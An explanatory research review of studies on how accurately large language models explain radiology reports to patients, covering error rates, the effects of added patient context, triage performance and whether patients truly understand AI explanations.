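Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Average helpfulness was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes. The clinicians therefore found the short summary about as useful as the full notes, though an automatic rater scored the full notes slightly higher. The clinicians' ratings for safety and accuracy did not differ significantly, partly because the answers without records already scored well.

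The comparison somewhat favours answers that used the records, because all the raters could see the full record. Knowing the person's history made a generic answer that would satisfy many people look less helpful. But a clinician reading an AI explanation of a scan would judge it in much the same way.

The records also brought new errors:

- **Confused timelines.** The automatic rater flagged these in 2.8% of answers with the summary and 5.7% with the full notes. One person asked about care after a skin biopsy, and Gemini based its answer on a biopsy from three years earlier, though the patient had probably had a newer one.
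- **Invented results.** When someone asked about a mammogram that wasn't in the summary, Gemini made up the results. With the full notes, it correctly replied that they were missing.
- **Too much weight on known conditions.** Asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini considered only causes already listed in the person's record. A clinician judged this potentially harmful.

Timeline errors seem especially dangerous in imaging, where the meaning of a nodule can depend on which scan came first. Sayres and colleagues also had an AI critic revise the flagged answers, which removed 98% of the timeline errors. But the same automatic rater found the errors and checked the corrections, so this figure is probably optimistic.

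In one experiment, AI models answered patients' questions slightly worse when given more than the radiology report, but the added information was mostly not clinical. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 simulated patient questions from 200 real reports at a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models, answered each question with the report alone and again with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. The added details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%, though the confidence interval (1.00 to 1.24) started at no effect.

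Shin and colleagues emphasise that in 317 of 6,000 pairs, the answer was fully correct without the details and worse with them. But the overall failure rate rose by less than one percentage point, which implies that roughly 250 other answers improved. Much of the change may just be ordinary variation from one answer to the next.

In one case, the radiologist's report on an 87-year-old patient who had fallen concluded that there was "no relevant change". Once told the patient's age, the LLM described a rib fracture that the report didn't confirm and gave advice on managing it. Age is a legitimate reason to suspect a fracture before a scan, but here it overrode the radiologist's reading of the scan.

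Test results can mislead as well. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They asked ChatGPT Health how urgently each patient needed care. The added findings raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because it sent fewer people with minor illnesses to a doctor. The findings did not help in emergencies, where ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 56.2% of responses with them and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

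In one scenario, a patient described suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line message in all 16 responses when the patient gave no test results, but in none of the 16 when the patient included normal ones, even though normal blood tests don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide. A patient who gives a chatbot a normal scan and describes a worrying symptom could be falsely reassured in the same way.

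### When patients decide what to tell the chatbot

A patient who pastes a report into a chatbot has to decide what else to mention. The best-known evidence on how well people do this comes from a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. LLMs working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios, but people using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) adds that people with an LLM did no better than people without one, and attributes the gap to users' difficulty providing the necessary context. The Oxford study first appeared in 2025, so it covers none of the current models.

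Doctors learn to ask for what patients don't volunteer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

Patients can also steer a chatbot towards the wrong answer. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, having family or friends play down the symptoms raised the share of responses with a changed level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%, although 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewing LLM answers to real patients' questions found that when someone assumed a diagnosis, such as lymphoma, the LLM discussed it without first asking about other symptoms. A patient who reads "enlarged lymph nodes" in a report and asks about lymphoma treatment could easily get this kind of answer.

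The most widely quoted result from the ChatGPT Health test is that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. The test also required the tool to choose one of four levels of urgency, which a real conversation wouldn't, and predates the product's wider release in July. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of underestimated urgency from 2% to 17.2% for other tools, and no serious harm attributed to them.

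**Chatbots that ask questions**

One argument for chatbots is that they can take a history themselves. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google chatbot that suggested causes for their symptoms. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead. The other four drew out more information, using standard medical questions or questions the LLM chose, and were on average 27.6% more accurate. Whether doctors or the LLM had chosen the questions made no significant difference.

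In 517 cases, clinicians read the same conversations and suggested their own diagnoses, and the chatbot's lists were more likely to include the correct one. The comparison relied on users' self-reported diagnoses, and the clinicians couldn't ask questions. The result still suggests that a chatbot can gather a good deal of useful information from a conversation if it asks for the right facts.

Most chatbots didn't ask people for context by default in 2025. In a blinded study of 130 people who had their own health questions, Sayres and colleagues compared an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to seek context. The ordinary version asked nothing in 90% of its first replies, while the trained version asked specific questions in 88%. For example, it asked someone with a recent test result whether they had had any infections, surgeries or injuries. People found the trained version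 more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but were neutral about which they would rather use in future. The study didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate.

The layout of the chatbot's questions made a surprising difference. In an earlier round of interviews, the questions appeared inside or after long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The later version displayed questions separately from answers.

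AI's other advantage is availability. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Someone who opens a scan report on a Friday night may have no clinician to ask until Monday. Without a chatbot, they might search the web or spend the weekend worrying.

**How far this applies to imaging**

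Nearly all of these experiments were about symptoms. A patient with a radiology report has one advantage, because a radiologist has already examined the images and someone who pastes the whole report can't leave out the main finding. The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% in the Oxford study therefore probably overstates what patients lose when they ask about a scan. But they still have to decide whether to mention an old cancer, a new symptom or an earlier scan, and may not realise that these matter.

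There is little direct evidence on imaging. In *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues (2026) judged that patients' direct use of LLMs "remains largely unevaluated". The meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at chatbot dialogues. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) tests conversations about radiology reports, but the patients are simulated, and the LLM playing the doctor receives the images and patient information along with the report. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, real patients rated single, unpersonalised answers to questions unrelated to their own scans.

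Some tools built for radiology reports don't collect context about the patient either. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* (Doshi, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes Rads-Lit, a website that ran on an early OpenAI model. The researchers worried that patients write poor prompts, so they tried 79 and built the best one into the site. It instructed the LLM to act as a health literacy tool and interpret the finding at a fifth-grade level. Patients don't have to write a prompt, but the LLM still receives no information about them beyond the finding they paste in.

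A tool could begin by asking why the patient had the scan, whether they have ever had cancer, and whether they have had a similar scan before. Most patients could answer these questions without medical training, but they couldn't tell the tool about a treatment plan their doctor hasn't yet discussed with them.

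## How often are AI explanations wrong, and how serious are the errors?

The best available estimate is that about 7% of AI explanations contain an error, and about 1% contain a clinically significant one, which could change what a patient believes about the diagnosis or its severity. Both figures come from a February 2026 meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Reviewers in the studies it pooled mostly compared the explanation with the report, so they would usually have missed an explanation that matched the report but misled a particular patient.

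### The pooled rates

The 38 studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 2022 and 2025. They produced 12,922 simplified reports, which 121 clinicians and 387 lay people assessed. Thirty-five of the studies used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4. Only 17 studies measured error rates, and the pooled figures are based on even fewer.

| | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Reports with an error |
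|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error (wrong, missing or invented information) | 7.2% | 5.1–10.0% | 13 | 353 of 7,774 |
| Clinically significant error | 0.9% | 0.6–1.5% | 2 | 38 of 4,037 |

The 7.2% figure is higher than the 4.5% obtained by dividing 353 by 7,774 because Alabed and colleagues used a random-effects model. This model assumes that the true error rate varies between studies, so it gives small studies more weight than their size alone would. Error rates must therefore have been generally higher in the smaller studies.

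Alabed and colleagues describe the variation between studies as very high and could not adjust for its likely causes, which include the type of scan, the LLM version and reviewers' scoring methods. Because of this variation, the error rates that hospitals might get with their own models and reports span a much wider range than the interval of 5.1% to 10.0%, which reflects only the uncertainty in the average.

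At the high end of reported error rates is *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow* (Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrote 45 simplified versions of three invented reports, and 15 radiologists assessed them. In about a third of the versions, the radiologists found errors that could lead patients to harmful conclusions. At the low end, *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma* found no hallucinations in GPT-4o's explanations of spinal fractures.

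Newer models probably account for some of that gap, and differing definitions also contribute. The spinal study counted content as a hallucination only if it was completely fabricated, false and unrelated to the report. The Stanford stress test, which found a rate of 63%, counted any unsupported recommendation or description.

The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per finding or per report. In *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports*, Serna, Sohn and Yu tested OpenAI's o3-mini at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), on 20 synthetic CT and MRI reports containing 99 findings. With each of three prompts, a radiologist found one clinically significant hallucination, which is about 1% of findings but 5% of reports. The per-report rate is more relevant to patients, who read the whole report.

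Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues, 2026), three orthopaedic surgeons each rated the same 100 GPT-5 explanations from 1 to 5 on multiple criteria. At least one surgeon gave 20 of the explanations a score of 3 or less, but no two surgeons gave such a score to the same explanation on the same criterion. One surgeon gave 32 of the 39 low scores. The surgeons agreed that the explanations were generally good, but their agreement on which ones were weaker was close to chance. The reported error rate would have been 20% if one surgeon's low score were enough to count as an error, but zero if two surgeons had to agree on the fault.

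### What the rate means for a hospital

A hospital that released 1,000 unreviewed explanations a day would send out about nine with a clinically significant error (0.9%), with a confidence interval of 6 to 15. Nine a day is about 3,300 a year. Another 60 or so explanations a day would contain a lesser error.

Not all of the nine would harm a patient. If patients opened the explanations as often as Mayo Clinic patients opened their reports in 2022, they would read roughly seven of the nine, and a clinician might correct some of those at the next appointment. Nobody knows how many would lead to a missed scan or needless alarm, because none of the 38 studies evaluated real-world use.

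The range of 6 to 15 is also too narrow to use as a forecast, because it comes from two studies. A hospital with a weaker model or more complicated patients could fall outside it.

### Why clinicians rate accuracy higher than safety

Clinicians in the meta-analysis rated AI explanations highly for accuracy but were less sure that patients should receive them. The scores below are averages on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

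| What clinicians rated | Mean score | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.53 | 4.30–4.76 | 14 | 1,113 |
| Accuracy | 4.45 | 4.27–4.63 | 27 | 11,400 |
| Suitability for release to patients | 3.93 | 3.10–4.77 | 3 | 165 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 | 3.10–4.51 | 6 | 122 |

Some of this difference could arise because different studies asked different questions. The two lower scores come from very few reports, and their intervals overlap with the one for accuracy. But the gap also appears when the same clinicians answer both questions. In *Feasibility and acceptability of ChatGPT generated radiology report summaries for cancer patients* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), 12 clinicians rated ChatGPT's summaries of five MRI reports. The average score was 4.0 for factual correctness, 3.5 for potential harm and 3.1 for how likely the clinicians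 were to send the summary to the patient. When Doshi and colleagues tested their Rads-Lit website, radiologists agreed that the output was free of inaccuracies in 85% of 300 ratings, but were comfortable sharing it without supervision in only 77%.

A rare, serious error barely changes an average accuracy score. If 99 explanations score 5 for accuracy and one scores 1, the mean is 4.96, even if that one wrongly told a patient that their cancer had returned. A clinician deciding whether to release explanations without reading them first has to consider the risk of such an error.

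Rating accuracy also requires a different judgement from rating potential harm. Clinicians rate accuracy by comparing two texts, but to rate potential harm they have to imagine a patient reading the explanation with no one to ask. Alabed and colleagues attribute the lower scores to concern about errors, oversimplification and the anxiety of reading results without context. That anxiety would remain even if the LLM made no mistakes.

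### Omissions, wrong inferences and invented advice

AI explanations seem to omit information more often than they misstate it, at least when the report is long. In *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging*, Khazanchi, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain 93 MRI reports on patients who later had back surgery. A spine surgeon found a major omission in 35% of the explanations and a major inaccuracy in 6%. "Major" meant that the problem could affect a treatment decision, for example by misstating which nerve was compressed.

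In one case, the report described the lower spine level by level and listed moderate narrowing of the central canal at only one. GPT-4 merged nearly all the levels into a sentence about "various degrees of narrowing". A patient reading this couldn't tell where the problem was worst, which is probably what they would most want to discuss with a surgeon.

The severity grades also depend heavily on the surgeon's judgement. One report mentioned "fatty atrophy" of the back muscles, meaning that fat had replaced wasted muscle. GPT-4 wrote that the muscles had lost some of their normal fat, which is almost the reverse. The surgeon classed this error as minor, presumably because it wouldn't change the treatment.

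Sometimes the omissions are deliberate. Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification*, built a tool at a cancer centre in New Delhi that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain CT reports in English and Hindi. They designed it to favour readability over minor detail. In a test on 100 reports from patients with colorectal cancer, two senior radiologists judged 97% of the explanations accurate and found no missing cancer findings or other findings that needed action. They would have released 92% unchanged. Yet 39% of the explanations left out something minor:

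| Omitted finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Changes after surgery | 12% |
| Kidney cysts | 9% |
| Enlarged organs | 7% |
| Incidental lung lesions | 6% |
| Benign bone changes | 5% |

Leaving out a kidney cyst may well make the explanation better, but a patient whose portal shows both texts will see the cyst in the report and may wonder why the explanation doesn't mention it. Omitting the lung lesions is more debatable, since bowel cancer can spread to the lungs. The radiologists considered these lesions unimportant, but an LLM instructed to drop minor findings has to classify the findings in each report itself.

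The three inaccurate explanations were more serious. One, in Hindi, assumed that the patient had already had surgery. Another described thickened tissue after an operation as recurrent cancer, and the third interpreted bladder wall thickening as a sign that the cancer was progressing. In the last two cases, the LLM had detected the finding but gave it a meaning that the radiologist had not. A trial in Munich also found that an LLM introduced clinically relevant errors into simplified cancer CT reports, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025).

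In the shoulder study, every fault that Erdem and colleagues identified in the low-scoring explanations was either an omission or an understatement of how extensive or severe the problem was. Those errors would tend to falsely reassure patients, whereas the two misreadings of thickening in New Delhi would have alarmed them.

Invented advice is harder to quantify because most studies, apart from the Stanford stress test, don't count it separately. Erdem and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for advice, including what treatment is generally recommended and what the patient should avoid, because patients often ask this. The surgeons considered the advice in their overall scores, but nobody checked it separately against a clinical standard.

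The length of the original text may partly explain which errors a study finds. In Khazanchi and colleagues' study, the reports averaged 412 words and the explanations 400, so GPT-4 had to cut other material to fit its definitions. The Stanford LLMs, which were given only the impression, tended to add material.

### Which models make more errors?

Models must be compared on the same reports to tell whether differences in their error rates come from the models or from the difficulty of the task. Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, gave 60 fictional German reports to three LLMs. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers. Llama-3-70b and Mixtral-8x22B are open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers so that patient data stays on site. Two radiologists looked for errors that could harm a patient, such as saying that a cancer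 started in the liver when the report described one that had spread there.

The table sets their results beside those of the other studies.

| Model | Source | Explanations tested | Serious errors, as each study defined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Jeblick and colleagues | 45, from three invented reports | Potentially harmful error in about a third |
| GPT-4 | Khazanchi and colleagues | 93 spine MRI | Major omission in 35%, major inaccuracy in 6% |
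| GPT-4o | Proff and colleagues | 60, mixed scans | None |
| Llama-3-70b | Proff and colleagues | The same 60 reports | Potentially harmful error in 8.3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Proff and colleagues | The same 60 reports | Potentially harmful error in 10% |
| o3-mini | Serna and colleagues | 20 CT and MRI per prompt | Clinically significant hallucination in 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Garg and colleagues | 100 cancer CT | Inaccurate in 3% |

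The definitions and reports differ too much to rank all seven rows. The German comparison is more reliable, and the difference between GPT-4o and each open-weight model was statistically significant. GPT-4o made no clinically significant errors in 60 explanations, but that doesn't show it was safe. A model that made such errors in 0.9% of explanations would still have a better than even chance of making none in 60.

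Lay readers in the German study found Llama-3-70b's explanations about as easy to understand as GPT-4o's, so a hospital that chose a model by how clearly it wrote could miss the difference in errors. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a test of very small open-weight models on Spanish medical reports, not specifically radiology, in which all four model families oversimplified, hallucinated and sometimes wrote incoherently.

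Newer models generally seem to be more accurate. In the meta-analysis, GPT-4 scored 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5 4.09. The largest study in the meta-analysis covered 6,174 MRI reports from patients with known tumours and compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 was better at recommending treatment, but both models misread medical terms and hallucinated, according to Radiology Business' *Chatbots offer patients more appropriate MRI explanations than experts, study shows*.

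**Prompts**

Better instructions can reduce omissions. Khazanchi and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 57 explanations with any fault again, with five examples of flawless explanations in the prompt. Major omissions fell from 58% to 7%. Major inaccuracies fell from six to two, which could be chance. The team retested only the reports that had gone badly the first time, so some of the improvement may also be chance, and a single surgeon did all the grading.

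The UCSF team tried the instructions that the Stanford prompts lacked. In two of its three prompts, it told o3-mini to preserve the radiologist's level of confidence and to give next steps only if the report contained them. The longest and strictest prompt also banned words such as "small" and "mild" unless the radiologist had used them. With that prompt, o3-mini's descriptions were medically accurate for 94.6% of findings, against 89.2% with the plain request "Explain this radiology report to me". The difference is encouraging, but it wasn't statistically significant with so few findings, and o3-mini still produced a clinically significant hallucination with the strictest prompt.

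**Models released in 2026**

The pooled rates don't cover any model released in 2026, because Alabed and colleagues stopped searching for studies in November 2025. Recent studies can also test older models. Proff and colleagues published in February 2026 but tested versions from June 2024, and Erdem and colleagues ran their test in February 2026 on GPT-5, a 2025 model.

One study includes a 2026 model, GPT-5.3. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked both models to explain 12 reports on patients with lung cancer or lymphoma. Nuclear medicine physicians rated ten of GPT-5.3's explanations highly appropriate and found only minor faults in the other two. Twelve reports are far too few to estimate a rate of serious errors.

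GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-R1 had more trouble when a question went beyond the text of the report. Duan and colleagues removed the cancer stage from the reports and then asked for it in six cases. The models gave inappropriate answers to the same two questions, both about lung cancer. In ten difficult cases that the hospital's doctors had initially misdiagnosed, each model ranked the correct diagnosis first only once. These ten cases tested diagnosis rather than explanation, but a patient who has read an explanation may well ask what stage the cancer is or what else it could be.

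The general trend suggests that current models have an error rate below the pooled 0.9%, but nobody has yet published a rate for them from a large set of radiology reports.

### Do errors cluster in indeterminate results?

None of these studies gives separate error rates for indeterminate and clear-cut findings, or for categories such as BI-RADS 3 and 4A. The evidence on this question consists of individual cases, several of which involve ambiguous findings.

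The clearest errors are the two misread thickenings in New Delhi. Thickened tissue after bowel surgery can be scarring or returning cancer, and the LLM described both as cancer. The prompt's instruction to mention whether the tumour had spread may have contributed, because it encourages a yes or no even when the radiologist hasn't given one.

One of the staging errors had a similar cause. A patient with cancer in the right lung also had a nodule in the left, which could have been a second primary cancer or a metastasis. Duan and colleagues asked the models each question three times. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned both possibilities in its first two answers, but in the third it classified the nodule as a metastasis, which changed the patient's stage from IB, an early stage, to IVA.

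In a third example, from the spine study, the radiologist had described a 2.2 mm spot in the sacrum, at the base of the spine, as indeterminate, probably a harmless bone lesion "in the absence of known malignancy", and suggested considering a short-term follow-up scan. GPT-4 called it a small area "not clearly identified" and said that a follow-up scan was recommended. The surgeon recorded only a minor omission, because GPT-4 didn't say that the spot was a lesion. But the explanation also left out the likely harmless cause, the caveat about known cancer and the timing of the scan, and it turned a suggestion into a recommendation. If other reviewers grade similar omissions and changes as leniently, the published rates will understate the problem for indeterminate findings like this one.

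These cases don't prove that errors cluster, because two of three errors is a tiny sample and ambiguous thickening may be common in patients who have had bowel surgery. Most of the major omissions in the spine study seem to have concerned findings the radiologist was sure about, such as the location of a narrowing.

An average rate of 0.9% for clinically significant errors is compatible with very different risks for different patients. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 reports a day, 200 of them contain an indeterminate finding, and those 200 account for six of the nine clinically significant errors. The rate would then be 3% for patients with an indeterminate finding and about 0.4% for everyone else. If the errors were spread evenly, both groups would face the same 0.9%. To tell these situations apart, researchers would have to record both how certain the radiologist was about each finding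 and whether the LLM explained it correctly.

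## Do patients understand their results better, or only feel that they do?

Patients almost always rate AI explanations as much clearer than the original reports. Readers also tend to do better on questions with right and wrong answers, but the gain can be small, and some readers end up confident and wrong. Researchers know very little about what patients do afterwards, such as whether they turn up for the next scan.

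### Feeling informed and being informed

People can feel that they understand a result without knowing its key term, even when no AI is involved. Healio's *Information sheet after lung cancer screening results helpful, but discussion still needed* (2023) describes a survey in which 88% of respondents said they understood their results, but 45% said they didn't know what a lung nodule is. At least 33% must have given both answers. Some of them were probably right to feel informed, since a person needs to know the term only if their scan shows a nodule.

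Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking patients how clear a text is or how well they followed it. They measure tested understanding by asking patients what the scan found or what should happen next, and scoring the answers.

The difference matters for AI explanations because an LLM can write a clear explanation that is wrong. A patient could give the falsely reassuring rewrite of the 8 mm nodule report full marks for clarity. A quiz would reveal the mistake, provided the researchers took the correct answers from the radiologist's report and not from the explanation.

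### How patients rate the explanations

The best evidence from patients with a real stake in the result comes from Munich. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT Reports*, Prucker, Bressem and colleagues (2025) enrolled 200 adults with cancer having routine follow-up CT scans. Half received the standard report, and the rest received a version written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and checked by a radiologist. The ratings below come from Technical University of Munich's *AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025).

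| Patients who found the text | Standard report | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 17% | 81% |
| Easy to understand | 9% | 80% |
| Helpful | 29% | 82% |
| Informative | 27% | 82% |

Median reading time was two minutes with the AI explanation, compared with seven without it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Prucker and colleagues found that the odds of a better comprehension rating were about 13 times as high with the AI explanation. They describe this as improved comprehension, but the patients rated their own understanding. Patients could also see which kind of text they had, and the team assigned the texts alternately, so staff could predict which one each patient would get.

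One of the university's own examples shows why a rating isn't enough. The report noted a small pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart. The AI explanation mentioned the fluid, called it "a common finding" and said that the patient's doctor would decide whether it needed attention. This is easy to follow and probably comforting, but the quoted part of the report didn't call the fluid common, and in someone with cancer it can occasionally mean that the disease has spread. A patient would have no reason to rate the explanation lower for adding that reassurance.

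A smaller randomised trial in Vermont assigned 99 patients to four groups, all of which could read the standard report on the portal. One group got only that report, one also got a summary by Google's Gemini, one also got a patient-friendly report from the company Scanslated, and one got both additions. According to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*, the odds of reporting better understanding were 3.09 times as high with the Scanslated report as with the standard report alone, and 5.02 times as high with both additions. The group that got only the Gemini summary as an addition showed no clear gain, but with about 25 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit. The trial paper, *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension* (Berigan, Short and colleagues, 2024), lists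 a Scanslated affiliation for two of its eight authors.

Some of the enthusiasm in such studies could reflect what people think of AI. A randomised study in Kiel, Germany, avoided this by not telling readers that AI was involved. Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, gave 100 adults from a radiology waiting area either a fictitious brain MRI report or GPT-4o's version of it. Readers rated the AI version 4.00 out of 5 for clarity and structure, compared with 2.17 for the original. For overall impression, the ratings were 4.21 and 2.05.

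Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

In Kiel, the effect size (d) was 1.79 for clarity and 2.10 for overall impression. Both are very large, since by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Horr and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test comprehension.

RT Medical reports that patients at Emory University also said they understood their own reports better when they read them through a web application built on a newer model, GPT-5. But the application included clickable terms and videos as well as summaries. The gains that Alabed and colleagues pooled in their meta-analysis are also in perceived understanding.

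### What happens when researchers test readers

A University of Colorado study measured confidence and understanding in the same people (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*). Four patients read 30 reports on scans of the brain, neck and spine, each followed by a summary that GPT-4 had written in October 2023. After each text, the patients stated what they thought was the radiologist's main point, and the researchers compared their answers with a radiologist's.

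| Share of patients' responses | Original report | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident of having understood | 26% | 98% |
| Main point matched the radiologist's | 60% | 74% |

The patients' confidence that they understood their results rose by 72 percentage points, and their tested understanding rose by 14. They had understood the original reports better than they thought. With the AI explanations, they were confident nearly every time, so in about a quarter of the responses they must have been confident but given a main point that differed from the radiologist's.

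The summaries helped on balance. After patients read the summary, their answers moved closer to the radiologist's in 23% of cases and further away in 6%. But the patients were four volunteers from a hospital's patient advisory council, who can't represent patients in general. They also always read the original report first, so some of the gain may come from having a second look. Identifying the main point of a report that lists several problems is also partly a matter of judgement.

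The radiologists' comments suggest how a patient could feel sure they understood a result and still misunderstand it. One report put a patient's brain volume at the 6th percentile, meaning that about 94% of comparable people have a larger volume. GPT-4 called it "a bit below average", which is easy to understand but doesn't convey how unusual the result was. In 18% of their ratings, the radiologists said the summary underplayed a significant finding.

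A much larger randomised experiment found a smaller benefit. Alarifi, Almanaa and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, recruited 803 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half read a brain MRI report and the rest read a version by ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model named in any of these studies. Readers of the AI version averaged 5.78 on a seven-question quiz about the content, compared with 5.61 for readers of the original, a difference of about one correct answer for every six readers.

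Alarifi and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007) on a test that compares the ranks of scores. The evidence for a higher average score is weaker. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means is about −0.02 to 0.36 questions, which just includes zero.

The experiment may understate what ordinary patients would gain. Four in five participants had a university degree, and those who read the original got 80% of the questions right, which left little room for improvement. Many participants might also have rushed, and careless answers would hide some of any real benefit. They were paid 25 cents each, and only 27% reached the "adequate" level on a standard health literacy test, which is strange for such an educated group.

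Still, both studies used a single brain MRI report, yet the gap in rated clarity was 1.79 standard deviations in Kiel, while the gap in quiz scores among the online volunteers was 0.12. Some of this difference must be due to the readers, since the Kiel participants were 64 on average and only 22% had a degree. But a hospital that saw only the Kiel ratings could easily expect patients' knowledge to improve far more than Alarifi and colleagues measured.

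**The lung screening survey**

The most encouraging test results come from a UCSF survey of 1,815 US adults in July 2025. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes how the volunteers, recruited online to be nearly representative of the US population, read three real lung screening reports with the names removed. One was negative, one showed no cancer but had complicated incidental findings, and one was highly suspicious for cancer. They answered questions after each original report, then read a radiologist-reviewed ChatGPT version and answered again.

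The survey in *AI summaries clarify lung screening results* tested whether people could identify the main finding and the expected next step. Scores improved for all three reports. The gains were larger for the two harder reports, because most people already understood the main finding of the negative scan. The gains were clearest for the next step. People who rated their own English as poor improved most, and they are probably among the patients who have the most trouble understanding the original reports.

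Some people still got the next step wrong after reading the explanation, and many asked for more guidance on what to do and how soon. The survey also had no group that read the original report twice, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions again with more time to think.

*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), in npj Digital Medicine, tested explanations in a clinical setting with 800 patients, after an initial evaluation of 320 reports. Simplified reports improved both perceived and tested comprehension, and more educated patients understood them better. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do best of the three LLMs. These gains were statistically significant, but so was the gain of a sixth of a question in the Mechanical Turk experiment, so significance alone doesn't show whether patients learned much. The paper also found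 inconsistent outputs and missing anatomical details, and recommends using the LLMs to assist radiologists, not as standalone tools.

### Can patients tell good explanations from misleading ones?

If patients disliked misleading explanations, hospitals could use their feedback as a safety check. *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) measured patients' preferences at two Milan hospitals. In February 2024, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite ten breast imaging reports in 50 words each. The set had one mammogram and one ultrasound report for each BI-RADS category from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). The study's 314 patients compared the originals with the AI versions, in random order and without knowing who had written which. They preferred the AI version in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations.

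Twenty physicians had each already rated the same ten AI texts. In 21 of their 200 ratings (10.5%), they considered the text potentially misleading. That percentage counts ratings, so it doesn't show how many of the texts were misleading. Nearly every physician could have objected to the same text, which would suggest one bad explanation, or about two physicians could have objected to each text, which would suggest differences of opinion.

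The patients' preferences barely changed with the seriousness of the result:

| BI-RADS category | Evaluations that preferred the AI version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% |
| 2 | 63.6% |
| 3 | 61.3% |
| 4 | 64.2% |
| 5 | 62.4% |

Differences this small could be due to chance. Magni and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLMs handled categories 1 and 2 well but had more difficulty with the complex ones. If that was also true in Milan, and patients could tell, their preference for AI should have dropped in the higher categories, but it didn't. However, the physicians' objections are published only as a single total, so we can't rule out that GPT-4 handled all five categories equally well, which would also explain the flat preference. The data give no sign that patients can detect a misleading explanation, though they may still be able to.

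There are good reasons to doubt that patients' ratings show better understanding. A patient would need to understand the original text to notice that an explanation had left out a word expressing uncertainty, but patients gave the originals a high score for comprehensibility in only 40% of ratings, compared with 68% for the AI versions. The questionnaire asked about simplicity, comprehensibility and empathy, but not accuracy. Of the three, comprehensibility best predicted which text patients chose, so they could prefer a misleading explanation because it was easy to read.

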